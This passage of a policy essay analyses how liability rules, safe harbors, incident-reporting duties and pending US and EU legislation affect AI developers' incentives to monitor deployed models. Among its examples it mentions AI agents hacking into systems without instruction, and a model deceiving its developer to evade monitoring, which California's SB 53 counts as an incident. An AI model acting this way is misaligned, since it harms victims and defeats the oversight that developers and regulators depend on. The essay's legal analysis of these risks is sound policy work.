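A reform that only made monitoring safe could leave AI developers in Cox's position, free to read warnings but with little legal reason to act on them. In the worked example with tracing at 40% and 90%, a developer under strict liability expects to spend $2.8m if it monitors and $1.6m if it doesn't. A reform has to close that $1.2m gap, either by making it more expensive not to monitor or by making monitoring cheaper.

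### Extra damages for developers that did not look

In their 1997 article on corporate misconduct, Arlen and Kraakman favoured combining strict liability with duties to police. A company would always pay something when an employee broke the law, and would pay more if it had not policed its staff properly. The basic payment encourages the company to prevent wrongs and to avoid business that does more harm than good. The extra payment gives it a reason to look for wrongs even though looking exposes it to more claims.

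Suppose a developer that monitored pays for the $100m harm in full, and a developer that didn't monitor pays x times that amount. Without monitoring, a developer expects to pay 4% × 40% × $100m × x, or $1.6m × x. That exceeds $2.8m once x is above 1.75, so double damages would be enough. Doubling damages for every developer made the problem worse in the earlier example, but here only a developer that failed to monitor pays double.

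The law needs a separate penalty for failing to report harm. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has caused $100m of harm, and the victims have only a 40% chance of tracing it to the developer without a report. If the developer reports the harm, it pays $100m. If it keeps quiet, it expects to pay less than that unless the damages for concealed harm exceed $250m, or 2.5 times the harm.

Ramakrishnan suggests several versions of this idea for legislators to consider. A developer that lost a tort suit would pay extra, to the victim or the government, if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or if it had not hired competent, independent auditors to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, the directors and officers of a developer without such auditors would have to compensate victims personally.

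Another version penalises a developer for lacking a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used, if the precaution would plausibly have prevented a catastrophe. A court could then judge a developer's monitoring against a rival's, even without agreed standards. The rule also rewards a developer that invents a good classifier, since its competitors would have to copy it. But competitors could argue that they are not "comparable", or developers could all tacitly avoid being the first to adopt a new precaution.

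Extra damages also have no effect on a developer that can't pay the ordinary ones. In the example, double damages make monitoring worthwhile only for a developer with more than $175m. Making directors personally liable would help, because they have money of their own, but companies usually promise to cover their directors' legal costs and buy insurance for them. A legislature would have to restrict both practices, and some capable people might then refuse to join the board.

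Second, extra damages multiply the cost of a court's mistakes. Double damages would no longer make monitoring pay if, in more than 22% of the cases traced to a developer, courts wrongly decided that it wasn't really monitoring.

### When nobody kept the logs

Courts already penalise parties that destroy evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, however, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to keep them from its opponent. The rule covers only lost records that the party should have preserved for litigation, so it does not affect a developer that never logged anything.

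A legislature could go further and have courts presume that a developer's model caused the harm if the developer could have kept logs and didn't. The developer could still try to prove otherwise. This presumption targets the tracing effect, but it would help only victims who already knew which developer to sue, such as a family that knew which chatbot their son had used and could show roughly what it told him.

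A presumption of knowledge might achieve more. In the worked example, when liability depends on knowledge and victims trace every harm, the developer monitors if it expects that it would otherwise lose more than 65% of cases. It might well lose that often if it had to prove that it did not know of a danger and could not reasonably have found out.

Much depends on how the law defines control of the logs. A developer could leave them in the cloud account of a customer, such as a bank, and argue that the customer was responsible for keeping them. It could also keep every conversation but no record of what its reviewers decided. The legislature would have to specify which records to keep and for how long. Users would lose some privacy because of the records kept. As a compromise, the law could excuse the developer if its customer kept the logs and the victim could get them.

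### Safe harbors and secret records

A safe harbor removes or reduces the liability of a company that follows an approved programme. If monitoring brought complete immunity, the developer in the example would pay only the $1m that monitoring costs, and would choose to monitor. The tracing, knowledge and control effects would disappear, since nothing in the logs could make the developer liable. But the victims of the remaining harm, which averages $2m, would get nothing from the developer. A partial safe harbor would make monitoring cheaper than not monitoring only if it cut damages to less than a third of the harm.

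A legislature could instead keep liability rules as they are and stop victims from using monitoring records in court. Congress did something similar for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can send reports on mistakes to specialised safety organisations, and patients generally can't use those reports in lawsuits, though their own medical records stay available.

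Hospitals have a reason to classify as much information as possible as protected. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), a woman died after spinal surgery in Kentucky, and her estate asked for the hospital's report on what had happened. The state's highest court held that the Act did not protect information that state rules already required the hospital to record. A version of the Act for AI could protect an engineer's candid memo about why a classifier failed, but not the conversation the classifier missed or a manager's decision to ignore a flag.

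Protecting the records would not be enough by itself. If victims couldn't use the logs and tracing stayed at 40%, monitoring would still cost the developer $1.8m, compared with $1.6m for doing nothing. Under negligence, the developer may also want to show the jury its records, as OpenAI does in *Raine*. A fair rule would have to stop it from producing only the records that help its case.

The more serious objection is that these protections may reward box-ticking. Suppose a developer can buy a sham programme for $0.2m, with a policy document and a dashboard that nobody reads, and that it prevents no harm and leaves tracing at 40%.

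| Rule | No monitoring | Sham programme | Real monitoring | Cheapest for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no reform | $1.6m | $1.8m | $2.8m | No monitoring |
| Double damages for not monitoring; courts never detect a sham | $3.2m | $1.8m | $2.8m | Sham |
| Double damages for not monitoring; courts detect three shams in four | $3.2m | $3.0m | $2.8m | Real monitoring |
| Victims cannot use monitoring records | $1.6m | $1.8m | $1.8m | No monitoring |
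| Complete safe harbor; courts never detect a sham | $1.6m | $0.2m | $1.0m | Sham |
| Complete safe harbor; courts detect three shams in four | $1.6m | $1.4m | $1.0m | Real monitoring |

With these figures, the choice between extra damages and a safe harbor matters less than whether somebody can recognise a sham monitoring programme. Courts are poorly placed to do this because they see a programme only after it has failed. A regulator could approve a programme in advance, but the approval would soon be out of date. Developers would find it harder to fool a regulator that sent unannounced test conversations through the service to see whether their staff caught them.

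Secrecy makes shams harder to detect because it protects the records that would expose them. It could also deprive the public of information. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs who have to prove carelessness have a reason to investigate and publicise a company's internal decisions. He cites research finding that private lawyers' investigations helped to start car recalls, and other studies finding that the damage litigation did to a company's reputation was a stronger deterrent than the payments.

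He also considers abolishing punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, which would weaken the knowledge effect under strict liability. He calls this "a heavy cost", because compensatory damages alone can give companies much too little reason to be careful.

### Duties that apply before anybody sues

Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the reasons not to investigate. He adds that even with better-designed damages, a developer that has already caused a ruinous harm may take bigger risks while the lawsuit is pending. A hurried new model might earn enough for the developer to pay the victims and survive, and if the model caused another disaster instead, the developer would have gone bankrupt anyway.

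In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. Because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, he now thinks the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce their models' risks, with independent parties checking that they do.

A direct duty to monitor can work even if no victim traces a harm to its source. In the example, the expected fine for not monitoring would have to exceed $1.2m. For a developer with only $30m, an expected fine of about $1.1m would be enough, and the developer could pay it. This is a large advantage over extra damages, which a small developer can ignore.

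California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with over $500m in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify and respond to such incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation.

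The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage, from a single event. It also covers injuries that follow theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over it. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, provided the deception shows that the catastrophic risk has increased. The deaths of Adam Raine and the people in Tumbler Ridge would probably not have triggered a report.

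SB 53 exempts the reports developers file with the state from California's public records law, so plaintiffs' lawyers do not automatically see them. The lawyers can still demand the underlying documents once they sue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Fines can reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Ramakrishnan points out that the California and New York laws both require safety protocols against serious crimes that models commit on their own initiative, as well as misuse by people.

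Both laws' reporting deadlines depend on what the developer has found out, so they give a developer a strong reason to report the incidents it discovers but a weaker reason to look for them. California's framework duty helps somewhat, because a large developer that promises in its framework to search for incidents must keep that promise. But the developer writes its own framework, and a cautious developer could promise very little.

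In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act comes much closer to imposing a duty to monitor. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to set up monitoring in proportion to the risk. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. A provider that fails to collect this data breaks the law, even if it is unaware of any problem with the system.

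The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. Article 72 will in effect start on 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The provider is often not the company that trained the model. A recruitment firm that builds a screening tool on somebody else's model and sells it under its own name has to monitor the tool itself.

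Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. A single death can be a serious incident, so this duty covers many more cases than California's. A breach of the duty might also help victims through the EU product directive's presumption of defect.

### Bills before Congress

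Federal proposals multiplied after the break-ins of 2026. Prosecutors would struggle to use the existing hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because they must prove that somebody knowingly gained unauthorised access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that accounts of OpenAI's incidents would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee told the agents to break in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that after several incidents a company can no longer claim it didn't know what its agents might do.

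Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend that law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes their AI Agent Accountability Act. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An agent's operator would be liable only if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.

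For developers, the bill combines constructive knowledge with a negligence standard. Not testing a model's hacking skills would be a poor defence, because it is now common knowledge that leading models have them. Most cases would probably depend on the safeguards. Murphy has warned that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison matters even at a company with no money, though it could also make staff more careful about what they write down.

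Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called the bill "upcoming" on the morning of 1 October. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it by that afternoon. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead. Many Republicans are reluctant to regulate at all, and President Trump has preferred a voluntary commitment from AI executives, which he called "morally binding".

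The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Democratic senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* says they could win by showing careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. In May 2026, PolicyRisk still listed the bill's status as introduced.

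The first two grounds depend largely on what a reasonable developer would have known and done. The last depends more on the outcome, so monitoring would save a developer money only by preventing harm. However, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* (Leake & Andersson) notes that the bill concerns defects present at deployment, so it would be a poor fit for a developer's failure to notice a new danger a year later. The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, so victims could still bring many negligence claims over poor monitoring.

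The proposed federal legislation would also make outsourcing less attractive. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. A large developer could not easily leave a start-up to face the lawsuits, so it would have a reason to monitor what the start-up did with its model.

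On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hugging Face was such a third party, since it had no part in OpenAI's tests. Trahan's stated aim of holding developers accountable for "harms caused by their agents" suggests that liability would depend on outcomes. Developers would then no longer benefit from not knowing what their agents do, though harms would still be difficult to trace. The draft's test for liability could change before anyone introduces the bill.

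Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed duty to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. No bill text had appeared by mid-September. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also gain the power to ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps.

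This duty depends on the developer's conduct, not on what it knew or whether anyone was harmed. A developer that had to prove on request that it had taken care would want good monitoring records. But the same draft would override state AI laws. If it replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act without imposing its own duty to report incidents, developers might have less reason to monitor after release than they do now.

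In June, Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte released another plan to override state rules, the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, developers of the most advanced models would have to report to the government and pay for outside audits or face civil penalties, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. These duties would also apply before any harm occurred. Because the audits would be mandatory, no developer could gain an advantage by not hiring an auditor.

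Whether a federal override of state "laws" stops ordinary tort suits depends on its wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. A federal statute barred states from having their own boat safety "law or regulation", but the US Supreme Court let her husband sue over the missing propeller guard because those words did not cover judge-made tort law. A similar dispute over AI could last for years, and developers would not know which liability rule they faced until it was settled.

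The RISE Act, from Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, protects developers more plainly. A developer would not be liable for errors when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses its product. According to PYMNTS, the developer would first have to publish the model's key design specifications and a model card describing it. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would also override state claims, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

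The exception for knowing misrepresentation could discourage monitoring. Suppose a model card states that a diagnostic tool rarely misses a tumour, but the developer's logs later show that it often does. A developer that reads the logs and leaves the card unchanged risks losing its immunity, while one that never reads them can say it believed the card. Lummis could fix this by making the immunity depend on reasonable monitoring and prompt corrections.

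Some narrower bills would change what developers have to record or control. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported, would direct the standards agency NIST to publish standards for securing AI agents, including tamper-proof logs of their actions. The Act would not make anybody liable by itself, but a court could use the standards as a benchmark when deciding what a developer should have known. In the earlier negligent supervision example, such a benchmark was enough to make monitoring pay.

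Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would repeal Section 230, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. Unless Congress replaced the protection for moderating, online services could again be treated as the publishers of users' posts because they moderate them, as Prodigy was.

The AI Kill Switch Act goes furthest in requiring developers to keep control of their models. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, report incidents to the Homeland Security Department, and preserve forensic records. The bill would therefore stop these developers from giving up control to reduce their liability,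 and they would find it very hard to comply if they published the models' parameters.
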